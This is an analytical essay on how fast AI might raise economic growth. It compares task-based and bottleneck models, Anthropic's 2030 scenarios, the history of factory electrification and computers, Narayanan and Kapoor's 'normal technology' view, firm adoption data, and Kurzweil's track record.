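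Critics dispute both inputs. *Eureka all day long* (2025) points out that the share of tasks rests partly on research from 2023, when AI systems could do far less on their own. Acemoglu also separates easy tasks, which have a clear measure of success, from hard ones such as diagnosing a cough or hiring the right person, where AI can only imitate average human performance. Korinek treats difficulty as a continuous scale, with AI becoming able to do harder and harder tasks. If so, the affected share has no fixed limit, and an estimate made in 2024 goes out of date.

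More recent data partly support each side. Korinek and colleagues estimate that people already use AI significantly in tasks that make up 14 percent of the economy's work, three times Acemoglu's share. But they assume people use AI only about one in ten times they do these tasks, so it is involved in about 1.4 percent of all work. Acemoglu's share looks too low as a limit on what AI can affect, but it is still higher than the share of work that involves AI today.

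The cost saving also looks low. Korinek and colleagues start from savings of 26 to 36 percent where people use AI, based on field trials and results at leading firms. An estimate from conversations with Claude implies that AI makes people about five times faster, a saving of 80 percent, but it covers only tasks that people chose to bring to an AI.

### How bottlenecks limit the gain

Acemoglu's product works well for small changes. For large ones, the result also depends on how the economy responds when some tasks become nearly free and others don't. A hospital whose billing, scheduling and note-taking were free would still need nurses and operating rooms. Bottleneck tasks are those that stay slow or expensive and so limit total output.

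The elasticity of substitution, written σ, measures how easily more of one task can make up for less of another. At zero, the economy needs every task in fixed proportions. At 1, people spend the same share of their income on a task however cheap it gets. Below 1, the share they spend on a task shrinks as it gets cheaper. If AI makes a fraction *s* of output free and σ is below 1, total output is multiplied by:

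(1 / (1 − *s*))^(σ / (1 − σ))

When σ is 0.5, the exponent is 1. Making a quarter of output free then multiplies total output by 1/0.75, an increase of a third, even with an unlimited supply of the goods in that quarter.

This calculation holds fixed the workers and machines in the other tasks. If everyone who used to do the free tasks moves into the other tasks, output from those also rises by a third, and total output rises by 78 percent (1.333 × 1.333). The table shows how the gain in output varies with σ and with whether people move.

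| Share of output made free | σ | Rise in output if freed workers and machines stay idle | Rise if they all move to other tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| A quarter | 0.2 | 7 percent | 43 percent |
| A quarter | 0.5 | 33 percent | 78 percent |
| Half | 0.2 | 19 percent | 138 percent |
| Half | 0.5 | 100 percent | 300 percent |

These are one-time gains, so the growth rate depends on how long they take. A rise of one third works out to 2.9 percent a year over ten years, or 15.5 percent a year over two. Afterwards, growth returns to its old rate unless AI takes over more work. Economists who agree on how much work AI will eventually do can therefore still disagree about whether it will disrupt the economy within two years or over a decade, mainly because they expect automation to happen at different speeds.

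A fast transition would also make the gain smaller. An office worker has time to become a nurse in ten years, but hardly in two, so more people would be left idle and the gain would be closer to 33 percent than to 78. High unemployment and high growth can occur together, but the unemployment reduces the growth.

### Jones's argument for modest effects

Charles Jones, a growth economist at Stanford, thinks AI will probably be the most transformative technology of the modern era, but expects bottlenecks to keep its effect on growth modest for a decade or two. Jones makes this case in "AI and Our Economic Future," published in the *Journal of Economic Perspectives* in summer 2026. The journal's managing editor summarizes the argument on the blog Conversable Economist.

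American income per person has grown about 2 percent a year since 1870, while electric light, the combustion engine, antibiotics, computers and the internet came into use. A desktop computer now has about 100 million times the power of the best machines of the early 1970s, but its users' productivity has risen far less. Some of those inventions also helped researchers find new ideas, yet the long-run growth rate did not rise.

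This is good evidence that one very cheap input can't lift the whole economy by itself. It is weaker evidence about AI that takes over many kinds of work within a few years, because the 2 percent record comes from a period when firms adopted each invention over decades.

In Jones's illustrative calculations, making software free would add only a little to output, because software makes up about 2 percent of the US economy. If AI replaced all cognitive labor, which Jones counts as half of the economy's inputs, GDP would rise by 19 percent. That matches the third row of the table, where σ is 0.2 and the freed workers add nothing elsewhere. With σ at 0.5, output would double.

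Nobody knows σ well, and that is the weakest point in this debate. Korinek and colleagues use 0.5, a value that traces back to one study of three broad occupational groups, and they note that other estimates range from below 1 to above 1. An elasticity for broad occupations may not apply to the small tasks that AI takes over one at a time, and past data can't show how firms would reorganize around work that costs almost nothing.

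Even Jones's 19 percent gain allows fast growth if it comes quickly. Spread over two years, it adds 9 percent a year, compared with 0.9 percent over twenty years. The blog predicts that changes of this size will take a few decades. The bottleneck calculation can't test that prediction because it doesn't cover the speed of adoption.

### When the same models give explosive growth

Growth can keep accelerating if AI removes the limits that labor puts on the economy. Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, describe two ways this can happen. Machines could do all the work needed to make more machines, so that capital replicates itself, or they could also do research, so that capital improves itself.

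Today, adding machines brings smaller and smaller gains because there are only so many people to use them. If machines can do every task, doubling the machines doubles output, and the growth rate becomes:

growth = share of output invested × output per unit of capital − depreciation

Korinek and colleagues put the US capital stock at about 3.5 years of GDP and depreciation at 5 percent a year. If the country invested a fifth of its output, and machines alone produced as much per dollar as today's capital does with workers, the economy would grow by 0.2/3.5 − 0.05, or 0.7 percent a year. Removing the need for workers is therefore not enough for fast growth. For growth of 18 percent a year, a machine would have to produce output worth its own price in about ten months, compared with three and a half years now.

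*Forecasts of AI growth extended* (Cunningham 2025) summarizes results from Korinek and Suh's (2024) model of a race between automation and capital accumulation. If AI can do all work within 20 years, growth rises about tenfold, to 18 percent a year. If it can do so within five years, output doubles every four years, which is growth of about 19 percent a year. In this model, faster automation therefore brings the boom forward but raises the growth rate only slightly.

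Wages fall by about 85 percent in the 20-year scenario. While enough tasks still need people, labor is scarce, and adding machines makes it more valuable. Once too few such tasks remain to keep labor scarce, a worker can earn no more than the cost of a machine that does the same job. Replacing people with machines causes both the economic growth and the fall in wages.

Research adds another source of growth. In the usual model, the growth rate of ideas depends on the amount of research and on how hard new ideas have become to find. A richer economy can't quickly produce many more human researchers, but when AI does the research, more output pays for more of it, which raises output again. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) describe this as restoring increasing returns to scale. Doubling the machines doubles output even without new ideas, and the larger research effort produces better ideas that raise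 output further. This feedback resembles the one inside AI companies but runs through the whole economy.

In "Past Automation and Future A.I.: How Weak Links Tame the Growth Explosion," Jones and Christopher Tonetti (2026) model the automation of both goods and ideas and reach a very different date. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, reports that they find output 4 percent higher by 2040, about 0.3 points a year, and a growth explosion that might become detectable some time after 2100. The weak links are tasks that people keep doing for a long time. With σ below 0.5, those tasks hold back everything else, including research.

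Korinek and Suh assume that AI will be able to do everything within a set period, so the weak links disappear within that period. Jones and Tonetti start from how automation has gone so far. Neither assumption comes from a measurement of what AI will be able to do in 2035, so the 18 percent and 4 percent figures follow from different beliefs about AI and are not independent evidence for either belief.

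In Epoch AI's GATE model, fast growth doesn't require full automation. *AI and explosive growth redux* reports growth above 20 percent a year when AI has automated only 30 percent of economically useful tasks, although growth above 30 percent requires automating 50 to 70 percent. The simpler calculation above gives a similar answer. GATE's default setting corresponds to a σ of about 0.6, at which making 30 percent of tasks free multiplies output by about 2.5 if the freed workers move to the remaining tasks. Spread over five years, that is growth of 20 percent a year. A lower σ delays the acceleration, and the five years are again an assumption about speed.

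### The Anthropic Institute's scenarios

*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, the September 2026 paper behind the scenarios in the first section, uses one model for the whole range of forecasts. Anthropic's institute published it, and Anthropic has an interest in the subject because it sells AI. But Jones is one of the five authors, and Acemoglu and Moll commented on a draft.

Growth in 2030 ranges from 2.4 percent in the modest scenario to 15.4 percent in the extreme one, based on the following assumptions.

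| Assumption for the start of 2030 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the economy's tasks that AI affects, percent | 20 | 30 | 50 |
| How often people or firms use AI for those tasks, percent | 20 | 40 | 60 |
| Share of all work done with AI, percent | 4 | 12 | 30 |
| Productivity gain where they use it, percent | 35 | 57 | 123 |
| Share of AI use that replaces the worker, percent | 50 | 75 | 90 |
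| New human tasks for every 100 automated | 50 | 25 | 0 |

A version of Acemoglu's product links the first four rows to TFP. Labor earns 60 percent of income, so the modest scenario gives a gain of 0.6 × 0.20 × 0.20 × 0.30, or 0.7 percent, where 0.30 is the 35 percent gain expressed as a logarithm. This equals Acemoglu's estimate, but it arrives by 2030. The extreme scenario gives 0.6 × 0.50 × 0.60 × 0.80, or 14 percent, twenty times as much. Each of the three inputs that change is only 2.5 to 3 times larger, so moderate disagreements about the inputs can multiply into a very large disagreement about TFP when they all go in the same direction.

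AI is involved in about 1.4 percent of work now. To reach 30 percent by the start of 2030, that share must double about every nine or ten months on average. The substantial scenario needs a doubling every 13 or 14 months, and the modest one every 28 months. Korinek expects the next year or two to show how fast capabilities, adoption and productivity are rising, according to Axios' *New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy* (2026). These measures can show which scenario is under way before GDP does.

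Research contributes almost nothing to these results. Even in the extreme scenario, the stock of ideas is only 0.6 percent larger in 2030 than it would have been without AI. The need for physical work slows research in the model, and new ideas don't make AI better. Korinek and colleagues say this estimate is probably a lower bound. The model therefore reaches 15 percent growth through the rapid automation of office work alone, without any self-improving research.

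Capital is a bigger problem for the extreme scenario, in which the capital stock in 2030 is 56 percent larger than it would have been without AI. If capital is normally worth 3.5 years of GDP, the extra machines, buildings and data centers are worth almost two years of GDP. Building them in three and a half years requires extra investment of roughly half of GDP every year, in addition to the usual fifth or so. The substantial scenario requires about 14 percent of GDP a year.

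The model does not explicitly include saving decisions that would rule this out. Korinek and colleagues assume that investment responds strongly to higher returns, because investors around the world can finance computing equipment and companies can build it in a year or two. If investment responds a third as strongly, capital is scarcer, and GDP in the extreme scenario is 21 percent above its path without AI instead of 32 percent. The average wage is then 9 percent below its path without AI instead of 10 percent above it.

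How quickly wages adjust matters less for GDP but a great deal for unemployment. If wages for cognitive work adjust at once, unemployment in the extreme scenario is 3.1 percent instead of 11.9, but those wages end up 42 percent lower than they would have been without AI. If wages adjust very slowly, unemployment reaches 15.2 percent. The loss to office workers is severe in either case, so the unemployment rate alone would miss much of it.

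### What US adults expect

The institute also surveyed 10,980 US adults in August 2026 through the polling company Morning Consult. The survey asked what AI would be able to do, how much people would use it, how much time it would save, whether it would work alone and how long displaced workers would need to find a new kind of job. Korinek and colleagues then ran the answers through their model, rather than asking respondents to forecast growth themselves.

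| Capability | Already possible | By 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Build and maintain a software product | 24 percent | 58 percent |
| Run a small online business with no employees | 19 percent | 52 percent |
| Make a Nobel-level scientific discovery | 12 percent | 39 percent |

Forty percent of the public surveyed thought AI would never make a Nobel-level discovery. The median respondent expected AI to match professionals on six of eight listed tasks by 2030, which is close to the extreme scenario. But they also expected people to use AI for only 40 percent of what it could do, with about half of that use replacing a worker. Like many economists, many members of the public thus expect AI to become capable soon but to take longer to affect the economy.

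The model's median results for 2030 are growth of 5.3 percent, GDP 8.6 percent above its path without AI and unemployment of 4.6 percent. The middle half of the growth results runs from 3 to 10 percent. These figures cover only the 3,259 people who answered every item, less than a third of the sample. Korinek and colleagues took the remaining settings, such as how many new tasks appear, from their substantial scenario, which helps explain why the public's median is so close to it. The survey helps show how people think about AI, but it provides little evidence about when growth will rise.

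### Moll and Imas's five assumptions

Moll and Imas agree that explosive growth is possible in theory, and they show that a standard textbook model can produce it with harmless-looking parameter values. But they argue that double-digit growth within 10 to 15 years requires five assumptions to all hold at once, and they have bet money on a related claim.

The first requirement is fast automation across a large part of the economy, though not all of it. In GATE, automating 30 percent of tasks is enough for growth above 20 percent, and in Anthropic's extreme scenario AI does 30 percent of all work and none of the physical work. The difficulty of automating work quickly is still probably the strongest objection to growth above 10 percent in 2027 or 2028. About 38 percent of American workers are outside the cognitive occupations, in jobs such as construction, cleaning and transport, where AI needs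 robots. Even in office work, AI has to spread through firms that handle private data and are responsible for mistakes.

Moll and Imas also argue that fast growth requires people to keep spending heavily on whatever AI automates. With σ at 0.5, if tasks worth a quarter of the economy become 90 percent cheaper, their share of spending falls from 25 percent to about 10 percent. The first halving of their cost raises output by 16 percent, but another halving after the 90 percent fall adds only 6 percent. Spending moves to messy jobs, scarce land and materials, and relational goods, which people value partly because another person provides them. In the interview *What remains scarce after AGI* (2026), Imas, who works on AI economics at Google DeepMind, and Philip Trammell of Epoch AI discuss relational goods as something that may stay scarce. That scarcity would limit growth over decades, but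 it can't prevent a short boom while AI takes over a large amount of existing work.

Someone must also buy the output, and firms must invest to produce it. In Anthropic's extreme scenario, workers' total income hardly changes, so owners of capital must buy or invest nearly all of the extra GDP. The model leaves out the risk that layoffs reduce spending and cause more layoffs. Believers in fast growth can answer that owners will reinvest the money in more machines. That would address the lack of demand, but fast growth would then depend even more on an investment boom.

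The fourth assumption, that AI causes no cyber incidents that destroy economic value, matters least for the growth rate. If an economy on course to grow by 15 percent lost 3 percent of its output to attacks, it would still grow by almost 12 percent. Attacks would have to be enormous or keep getting worse to hold growth below 10 percent. They could do more harm by making hospitals and banks afraid to give AI systems access to their computers, which would slow adoption.

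The last assumption is that AI automates research and development and so makes technology grow explosively. In May 2026, AI Frontiers found no clear rise in US patents per researcher and noted that drug approvals had not become faster. Such measures react slowly, since a drug that AI designed this year would take years to pass clinical trials, so they are weak evidence about the newest systems. More importantly, a burst of double-digit growth doesn't depend on this assumption, because Anthropic's extreme scenario reaches 15 percent almost without it, though growth probably does need it to stay in double digits after AI has taken over most office work.

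A list of five conditions can also make an outcome look less likely than it is. If the five were independent and each had a 60 percent chance of holding, all of them would hold only 8 percent of the time. But AI good enough to automate research would also be better at robotics, defending computers and helping firms adopt it, so if one condition holds, the others become more likely.

Erdil and Besiroglu made the fullest published case for the opposing view in 2023, three years before Moll and Imas wrote. They examined nine objections, including regulation, production bottlenecks and the pace of automation, and argued that none decisively ruled out growth ten times faster than today's. They consider such growth plausible but don't claim high confidence. An objection that isn't decisive could still delay fast growth, and a delay of five years would be enough to make the near-term view wrong.

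In Asterisk's debate *The Great Inflection?*, Besiroglu also argues that another acceleration would have precedents, since growth sped up greatly after farming began and again with the Industrial Revolution. Economies catching up with richer ones have also often grown by more than 10 percent a year. The economist Matt Clancy replies that a growth model becomes less reliable the further conditions move from those it was built to explain.

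Catch-up growth shows that countries can build factories, train workers and absorb new technology at that speed, but those countries could copy machines and methods that already worked elsewhere. China, the best-known case, invested around 40 percent of its GDP during its fastest decades. Anthropic's extreme scenario would require the United States to invest about 70 percent, unless foreigners financed much of the investment.

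## How earlier technologies spread: the evidence for a decade or more

In growth models, the speed of automation is an assumption. People who hold the decade view estimate it from history, mainly from electricity and computers, which changed nearly every industry but took decades to raise productivity. The best-studied case is the electrification of American factories between 1880 and 1930. The economic historian Paul David compared it with the spread of computers in a 1990 article, "The Dynamo and the Computer" (a dynamo is an electric generator).

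### Electric motors in American factories

A typical factory in 1880 had one source of power, such as a steam engine or a water wheel, which turned iron shafts that hung from the ceiling and ran the length of each floor. Leather belts connected the shafts to the machines. According to *From Shafts to Wires* (Devine 1983), machines had to stand in rows parallel to the shafts, whatever order the work required. The shafts turned all day even if most machines were idle, and one breakdown could stop the whole plant.

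Manufacturers probably first used electric motors in 1883, a year after Thomas Edison began selling power. Reliable motors of more than one horsepower followed in 1885. Early buyers usually replaced the steam engine with a motor and kept the shafts, belts and rows of machines. In one Connecticut textile mill, a single motor drove 1,200 looms this way.

Replacing a steam engine with an electric motor saved little. Energy was only about 0.5 to 3 percent of the cost of a finished product, and even the better electric systems that followed typically cut coal use by 20 to 25 percent, so the saving was less than 1 percent of total cost. In the early 1890s, steam was still cheaper for plants that used a lot of power.

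The larger gains came from rearranging the factory. The BBC's *Why didn't electricity immediately change manufacturing?* explains that small steam engines were very inefficient but small electric motors worked well, so a factory no longer needed one central source of power. Some manufacturers gave each group of machines its own motor, and later each machine. They could then arrange machines in the order of the work, use overhead cranes where the shafts had been, and build lighter, single-story factories. In 1901 an engineering professor wrote that manufacturers often reported getting 20 to 30 percent more output from the same floor space, machinery and workers. Those reports came from satisfied buyers, so ordinary plants may have gained less.

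Engineers knew about the gain by 1901, but it didn't appear in national figures until the 1920s. The growth rates below come from Devine's index of manufacturing output per hour.

| Year | Electric motors' share of factory drive power | Growth in output per hour over the previous ten years |
|---|---|---|
| 1899 | under 5 percent | 1.4 percent a year |
| 1909 | 25 percent | 1.3 percent a year |
| 1919 | just over 50 percent | 1.1 percent a year |
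| 1929 | 78 percent | 5.6 percent a year |

David and Wright (2003), in *General Purpose Technologies and Productivity Surges*, attribute the slow adoption of electricity largely to old factories that still worked and were therefore unprofitable to replace. Electricity also became much cheaper only after about 1914, when large regional utilities took over from small local plants. Then mass immigration from Europe ended, and industrial wages rose 50 to 70 percent relative to other prices within a decade. That gave firms a reason to use labor more efficiently, and the investment boom of the 1920s gave them the money to build new plants. Productivity growth sped up in 13 of 14 major industry groups, which suggests a general cause.

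This explanation weakens the case for using electrification to estimate when AI's effects will arrive. If the delay depended on old buildings, power prices and immigration law, there is no reason to expect another technology to take the same number of years. David's *Computer and Dynamo*, an earlier and longer version of the 1990 article, also stressed how much such transitions depend on circumstances.

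When the effect came in the 1920s, it was a historic boom but far from explosive growth. Total factor productivity rose 76 percent in manufacturing over the decade but only about 22 percent in the private economy as a whole, or 2 percent a year.

### Computers and the productivity J-curve

In 1987 the economist Robert Solow remarked that you could see the computer age everywhere except in the productivity statistics. US labor productivity had grown by roughly 1.5 percent a year since the early 1970s. From 1995 it grew almost twice as fast for about a decade, then slowed again.

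How long that took depends on when the count starts. The rise came 24 years after the first commercial microprocessor (1971) but only 14 years after IBM's personal computer (1981). If the count for AI starts with the release of ChatGPT in late 2022, a 14-year lag gives 2036 and a 24-year lag gives 2046. A 37-year lag, the time between Edison's first sales and 1919, gives 2059. If the count starts instead with the 2012 breakthrough in image recognition, a 14-year lag gives 2026, a decade earlier than counting from ChatGPT.

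Productivity can even seem to fall at first. *The Dynamo, the Computer, and ChatGPT* explains that businesses must invest in learning to use a new technology before it raises output. Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson call this pattern the productivity J-curve. Statisticians count a new machine as investment in the national accounts, but mostly leave out the time staff spend redesigning their work.

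Suppose a firm with 100 workers makes 100 units a year, and five of the workers spend a year reorganizing it around AI. Output falls to 95 units while hours stay the same, so measured productivity falls 5 percent, even though the reorganization is valuable. If all 100 workers then make 110 units the next year, measured productivity rises 16 percent, but the lasting gain is only 10 percent. The statistics therefore understate productivity growth during the reorganization and overstate it the year after.

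Flat productivity figures are therefore weak evidence that AI has failed. They are not evidence that it is working either, because time wasted on a bad reorganization looks the same in the data. The J-curve can also hide only a limited amount of growth. Measured growth is lower than true growth only while uncounted investment is rising as a share of output, so that investment would have to rise by about 1 percent of GDP every year to hide one point of annual growth. For a few years, this could hide the gains most economists forecast, but growth of 10 percent a year would be hard to hide.

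### Why Narayanan and Kapoor expect decades

Narayanan and Kapoor apply this history to AI in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*. They distinguish new AI methods, the products companies build from them, and the adoption of those products by people and firms, and argue that each stage has its own speed limit. In slides of the same title for a World Bank talk, Narayanan splits adoption into two stages and explains how to measure each.

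| Stage | Example | How to measure it | What slows it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Methods | Large language models | Benchmarks | Researchers crowd into the same ideas |
| Products | An AI code editor | Trials of how much it helps users | Making a capable system reliable |
| Early adoption | People making simple apps with AI | Surveys | Learning, and concerns about safety |
| Adaptation | Software tailored to each user | Economic indicators | Changes to organizations, laws and norms |

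Much of their evidence comes from high-stakes decisions. They compiled about 50 uses of machine learning to make decisions about individuals by predicting outcomes such as crime or child abuse, and found that most still relied on decades-old statistical techniques. Newer models are harder to check. The health software company Epic built a tool to detect sepsis that did well in the company's own tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which were sometimes to treat the sepsis the tool was meant to predict.

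Product development and adoption also depend on each other. Self-driving cars had to drive on real roads to collect the data that made them better, and safety limited how fast companies could expand the testing, so the process took more than two decades. Narayanan and Kapoor expect similar feedback loops in every industry, and sometimes in each firm, because much of what an organization knows isn't written down. *Lab vs. Life* identifies this as the main contrast with the AI 2027 scenario, in which a company develops superintelligence largely inside its own laboratory.

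The existence of these stages is hard to dispute, but they aren't enough to predict how long the process will take. Narayanan and Kapoor get "decades" from the record of electricity, computers and the internet, so their estimate depends on how closely AI's spread resembles theirs. The evidence on high-stakes decisions supports predictions of slow adoption in hospitals and courts. It is less relevant to advertising copy or spreadsheets, where a mistake does little harm.

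In September 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor answered common misreadings of their thesis in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*. They don't expect AI capabilities to stop improving, so neither a disappointing model nor a breakthrough should change anyone's opinion of the thesis. They say the world in 2027 will look much as it did in 2025. They acknowledge that their thesis may be wrong, and more likely so if AI learns to improve itself. Since then, METR has estimated that AI is already speeding up research at Anthropic, which makes that condition more important.

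They doubt that faster work will bring the expected benefit in some industries. In February 2026, Justin Curl and Kapoor applied the framework to legal services and argued that AI won't automatically make them cheaper. For example, if both sides in a lawsuit use AI to write twice as many motions, their clients save nothing.

### Using AI and reorganizing around it

The economists Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming found in a survey that about 40 percent of US adults used generative AI in August 2024, less than two years after ChatGPT appeared. Personal computers took three years to reach 20 percent. They also found that people adopted generative AI faster than the internet overall, but at work only about as fast as the PC.

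Narayanan and Kapoor object that the comparison ignores price and hours of use. A PC was expensive, while anyone with a browser could try ChatGPT for free. Most people in the survey used AI rarely, and it accounted for only 0.5 to 3.5 percent of all work hours. The estimated gain in labor productivity in the same study was 0.125 to 0.875 percent, assuming AI makes people 25 percent more productive while they use it.

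A smaller share of firms than of individuals had adopted AI. In the US Census Bureau's business survey, about 4 percent of firms used AI to produce goods or services in autumn 2023, and about 9 percent did in mid-2025. Most firms are small, so the share of workers at firms that use AI is higher. The share of firms using AI doubled roughly every year and a half over this period, much faster than electric motors' share of factory power, which took about six years to double between 1899 and 1919.

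The difference matters a great deal if it lasts. Korinek and colleagues estimate that AI is involved in about 1.4 percent of US work. Factory productivity took off when electric motors supplied about half of the power, and AI's share of work would have to double 5.2 times to reach half.

| Pace of doubling | Time for AI to go from 1.4 to 50 percent of work |
|---|---|
| Electric motors, 1899 to 1919: six years | about 31 years |
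| US firms using AI, 2023 to 2025: a year and a half | about 8 years |
| Anthropic's extreme scenario: nine or ten months | about 4 years |

The middle row's date of around 2034 is probably too early, because a firm can start using AI for one task much more easily than it can move half of its work to AI. Even that date is later than the near-term view predicts, though it is well before the one implied by electrification.

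The data on what firms do after adopting AI look more like the early years of electrification. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, studied 300 million records of software work at 718 firms and compared firms that adopted AI coding tools at different times. Both coding assistants and AI agents made programmers more productive, but the gains did not fully turn into more finished software. With agents, the delay came from code review, in which colleagues check each change. Reviews took longer and included more comments, and reviewers sent back more of the work for revision. These firms had sped up one step and left the next much as it was, as mills did when they attached electric motors to their old shafts.

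Mollick (2026), who studies management at the Wharton School, reports a similar pattern in *The Organizational AI Gap*, based on talks with executives whose companies adopted AI aggressively. In almost every company, a few teams of two or three people had become 10 to 100 times more productive than a year earlier, finishing the kind of projects that had previously taken dozens of people months. This led to infighting rather than a company-wide boom. Mollick writes that in a company of 10,000 people with powerful AI, each person just has a private account.

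The multiples are executives' impressions and probably describe the best cases. But if they are even roughly right, changing the organization is now the slow part, as it was in the factories of 1901. A small new company might then be able to do the work of a whole department elsewhere, without having to change an old organization first.

### Why AI might spread faster

An office can start using a new AI model with little new equipment and no new building, so the main cause of delay in David and Wright's account doesn't apply. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that releasing models instantly removes one step in diffusion, but think this has made it only slightly faster, because people must still change their habits. They point out that almost a year after OpenAI added "thinking" models to ChatGPT, fewer than 1 percent of users used one on any given day.

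This example became weaker when OpenAI released GPT-5. ChatGPT began choosing the model automatically, and the use of thinking models rose dramatically. OpenAI changed what a huge number of people used without requiring them to learn anything, which no maker of electric motors could do. But this works only while AI fits into what people already do. A company can't change a customer's approval process or staffing in the same way.

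AI can also help to install itself. An agent can write the software that connects it to a firm's old databases or draft the new procedures, whereas an electric motor could not help redesign a factory. In *LAIbor Economics*, Autor (2026) distinguishes explicit knowledge, which people can write down as rules, from tacit knowledge, which they learn through practice. With traditional computing, programmers had to write explicit rules for each process before a computer could take it over. AI can learn from examples instead, which removes a large part of the cost of computerization. This is one of the better reasons to think that AI may spread faster than electricity and the PC did.

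But AI can't learn from examples that nobody recorded. It has to work in a firm before it can learn how that firm handles a difficult client, and privacy rules may stop it from using what it learned at a competitor. In 2025 OpenAI was still sending engineers to help customers such as the tractor maker John Deere use its models. Fast improvement in the models can also slow adoption, since a firm that reorganizes around this year's model may have to reorganize again next year.

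The most serious challenge to the electrification analogy is that companies could sell AI as a worker instead of a tool. Labor is a much larger expense than power, which was at most 3 percent of a factory's costs. Suppose wages make up 60 percent of a firm's costs, and AI does a quarter of the work for a tenth of the price. Without redesigning anything, the firm saves 13.5 percent of its total costs (0.6 × 0.25 × 0.9), about 18 times what a factory could save on power.

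That requires AI that can do a whole job and be trusted with it. If someone has to check everything it produces, the saving shrinks and the delay moves to the reviewer, as happened in the firms Chen and Stratton studied. When Epoch AI tested the best models on its own work, they still fell short of an employee's standard. The historical lags would be a much less useful guide if a reliable AI worker existed, but they remain relevant until one does.

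### Competence and coordination

If firms are slow to reorganize, new firms made up largely of AI agents might replace them. Imas, Koh and Legg (2026), in *Organizing Intelligence*, published in late October, model how this could happen. Koh and Legg are Imas's colleagues at Google DeepMind. The three distinguish competence, which is skill at tasks such as coding and writing, from coordination, which is how well workers do together as a firm grows. In their worked example, output per worker in a firm of *m* workers is:

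*L* × e^(1.75*m*/(1 + *m*)) × (1 + *m*)^(*c* − 1)

Here *L* is the firm's competence and *c* its average coordination. The middle term is the gain from dividing up the work, which levels off as the firm grows. If *c* is below 1, the last term shrinks with size because people spend more time in meetings and lose information in handoffs. The most productive size is 1.75/(1 − *c*) − 1. That is 6 workers when *c* is 0.75, the example's value for a human coder or writer. It rises to about 17 when *c* is 0.9 and 174 when *c* is 0.99. When *c* is 1, there is no limit on the most productive size, and one giant AI firm can take over a large enough market. Greater competence raises output at every size but doesn't change which size is most productive.

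In the example, AI affects the pay of the 14 human workers before it affects their jobs. When AI matches the average person in both competence and coordination, all 14 stay employed, but specialists' wages fall by 30 percent and coordinators' by 46 percent. Wages fall because firms can copy AI cheaply and the price of what it makes drops. Imas expects the same order in the real economy, with wages changing before employment or market structure.

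Jobs then disappear in one of two ways. If AI gets better at tasks, a firm that employs both people and AI gradually replaces its specialists. If AI gets better at coordination, AI-only firms can undercut human firms. In one version of the example, raising *c* for AI from 0.80 has no effect on employment until about 0.85, when the number of employed specialists drops from twelve to zero. The drop comes well before *c* reaches 1, so a sudden loss of jobs doesn't require AI that coordinates better than any person.

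This could explain why AI has become much more capable while the economy has changed little. Imas and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which teams of AI agents failed on 41 to 87 percent of tasks, and a September 2026 interview in which the OpenAI researcher Noam Brown attributed less than 10 percent of recent breakthroughs to coordination among agents. But slow diffusion and unreliable AI systems would also explain these facts, so this evidence doesn't show that their model is right. Imas and colleagues call their formula a little "ad hoc" and describe the results as scenarios rather than forecasts.

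The model also leaves out how long adjustment takes. It compares economies that have already adjusted to AI at different levels of ability, so a "sudden" drop in employment is a large drop caused by a small improvement in AI, and it could still take years. An AI-only insurer that could undercut every competitor, for example, would first need a license, capital and customers willing to trust it with their claims.

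## Kurzweil's forecasts and how they have been graded

Most forecasts of AI's effects are too recent to check. But Ray Kurzweil, an American inventor who built early text-scanning and speech-recognition systems, has published dated predictions about computers since 1990, and many of the dates have passed. He extends an exponential trend until it reaches a chosen level, as do people who extrapolate METR's time horizons. Graders have scored his predictions at anywhere from 7 to 94 percent correct.

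### The law of accelerating returns

Kurzweil calls his main idea the "law of accelerating returns". In *How My Predictions Are Faring*, Kurzweil (2010) says it applies only to information technology. He argues that the amount of computing, memory or data transmission a dollar buys grows exponentially, barely disturbed by wars and recessions, because engineers use the latest technology to build the next. Each approach eventually reaches its limits, as vacuum tubes did in the 1950s when engineers could no longer shrink them, and this gives researchers a reason to develop a replacement. He counts Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of components on a chip, as the fifth such approach.

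Kurzweil's main evidence is a chart of computing per dollar that starts with the machines used for the 1890 US census. On a logarithmic scale the points bend upward, so he calls the growth "doubly exponential", meaning that the doubling time gets shorter. By 2010 he put the pace at about one doubling a year, which multiplies computing per dollar by about 1,000 in ten years and a million in twenty.

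The chart describes the past well, but it can't show that the next approach will be ready when the current one runs out. Kurzweil's idea also depends on what counts as an information technology. He excludes razors, whose makers kept adding blades for a while, but includes medicine, because researchers can now read and edit genes. On that basis, he predicted in 2010 that in 20 years medical methods would be a million times more powerful for the same cost. The cost of reading a genome did fall exponentially, but faster computers do little to shorten clinical trials.

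### From computing power to a date

Kurzweil's target was the computing power of the human brain, which he put at 20 million billion calculations per second (100 billion neurons, times 1,000 connections each, times 200 calculations per second). He expected a top supercomputer to reach that speed by 2009 and, according to *Some of Kurzweil’s predictions in 1999 about 2019*, a $1,000 computer to match it by 2019. If the supercomputer cost $100 million, the price of that much computing had to fall 100,000-fold in ten years, which takes 16.6 halvings, or about one every seven months.

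IBM's Sequoia reached the supercomputer target in 2012, only three years late. The personal computer was much further off. *Kurzweil's bad predictions about 2019* (2019) cites 11 trillion operations per second for an Apple desktop that cost more than $10,000, which is about 1,800 times too slow, or nearly 11 doublings. At one doubling a year, even desktops at that price would not reach Kurzweil's target until about 2030. Chips made for AI do many more operations per second at low precision, so the gap depends on which operations count.

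Kurzweil expected the software for human-level AI to come from scanning the brain, working out its methods and copying them. He thought researchers would have a full simulation of the brain by around 2029, which is also his date for AI that can pass as human. Companies instead built the language models that can now hold a conversation by training them on huge amounts of text. If human-level AI arrives by 2029, Kurzweil will have been right about the date but wrong about how the software would be developed. He would still deserve some credit for his argument about hardware, because nobody could have trained these models without very cheap computing.

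### The main dated forecasts

| Source | Forecast | Date | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| *The Age of Intelligent Machines* (1990) | A computer beats the world chess champion | by 1998 | IBM's Deep Blue won in 1997 |
| *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999) | More than 100 statements about technology, work, health and war | 2009 | disputed |
| The same book | About 100 more, many about virtual reality and talking to computers | 2019 | mostly false in 2019 |
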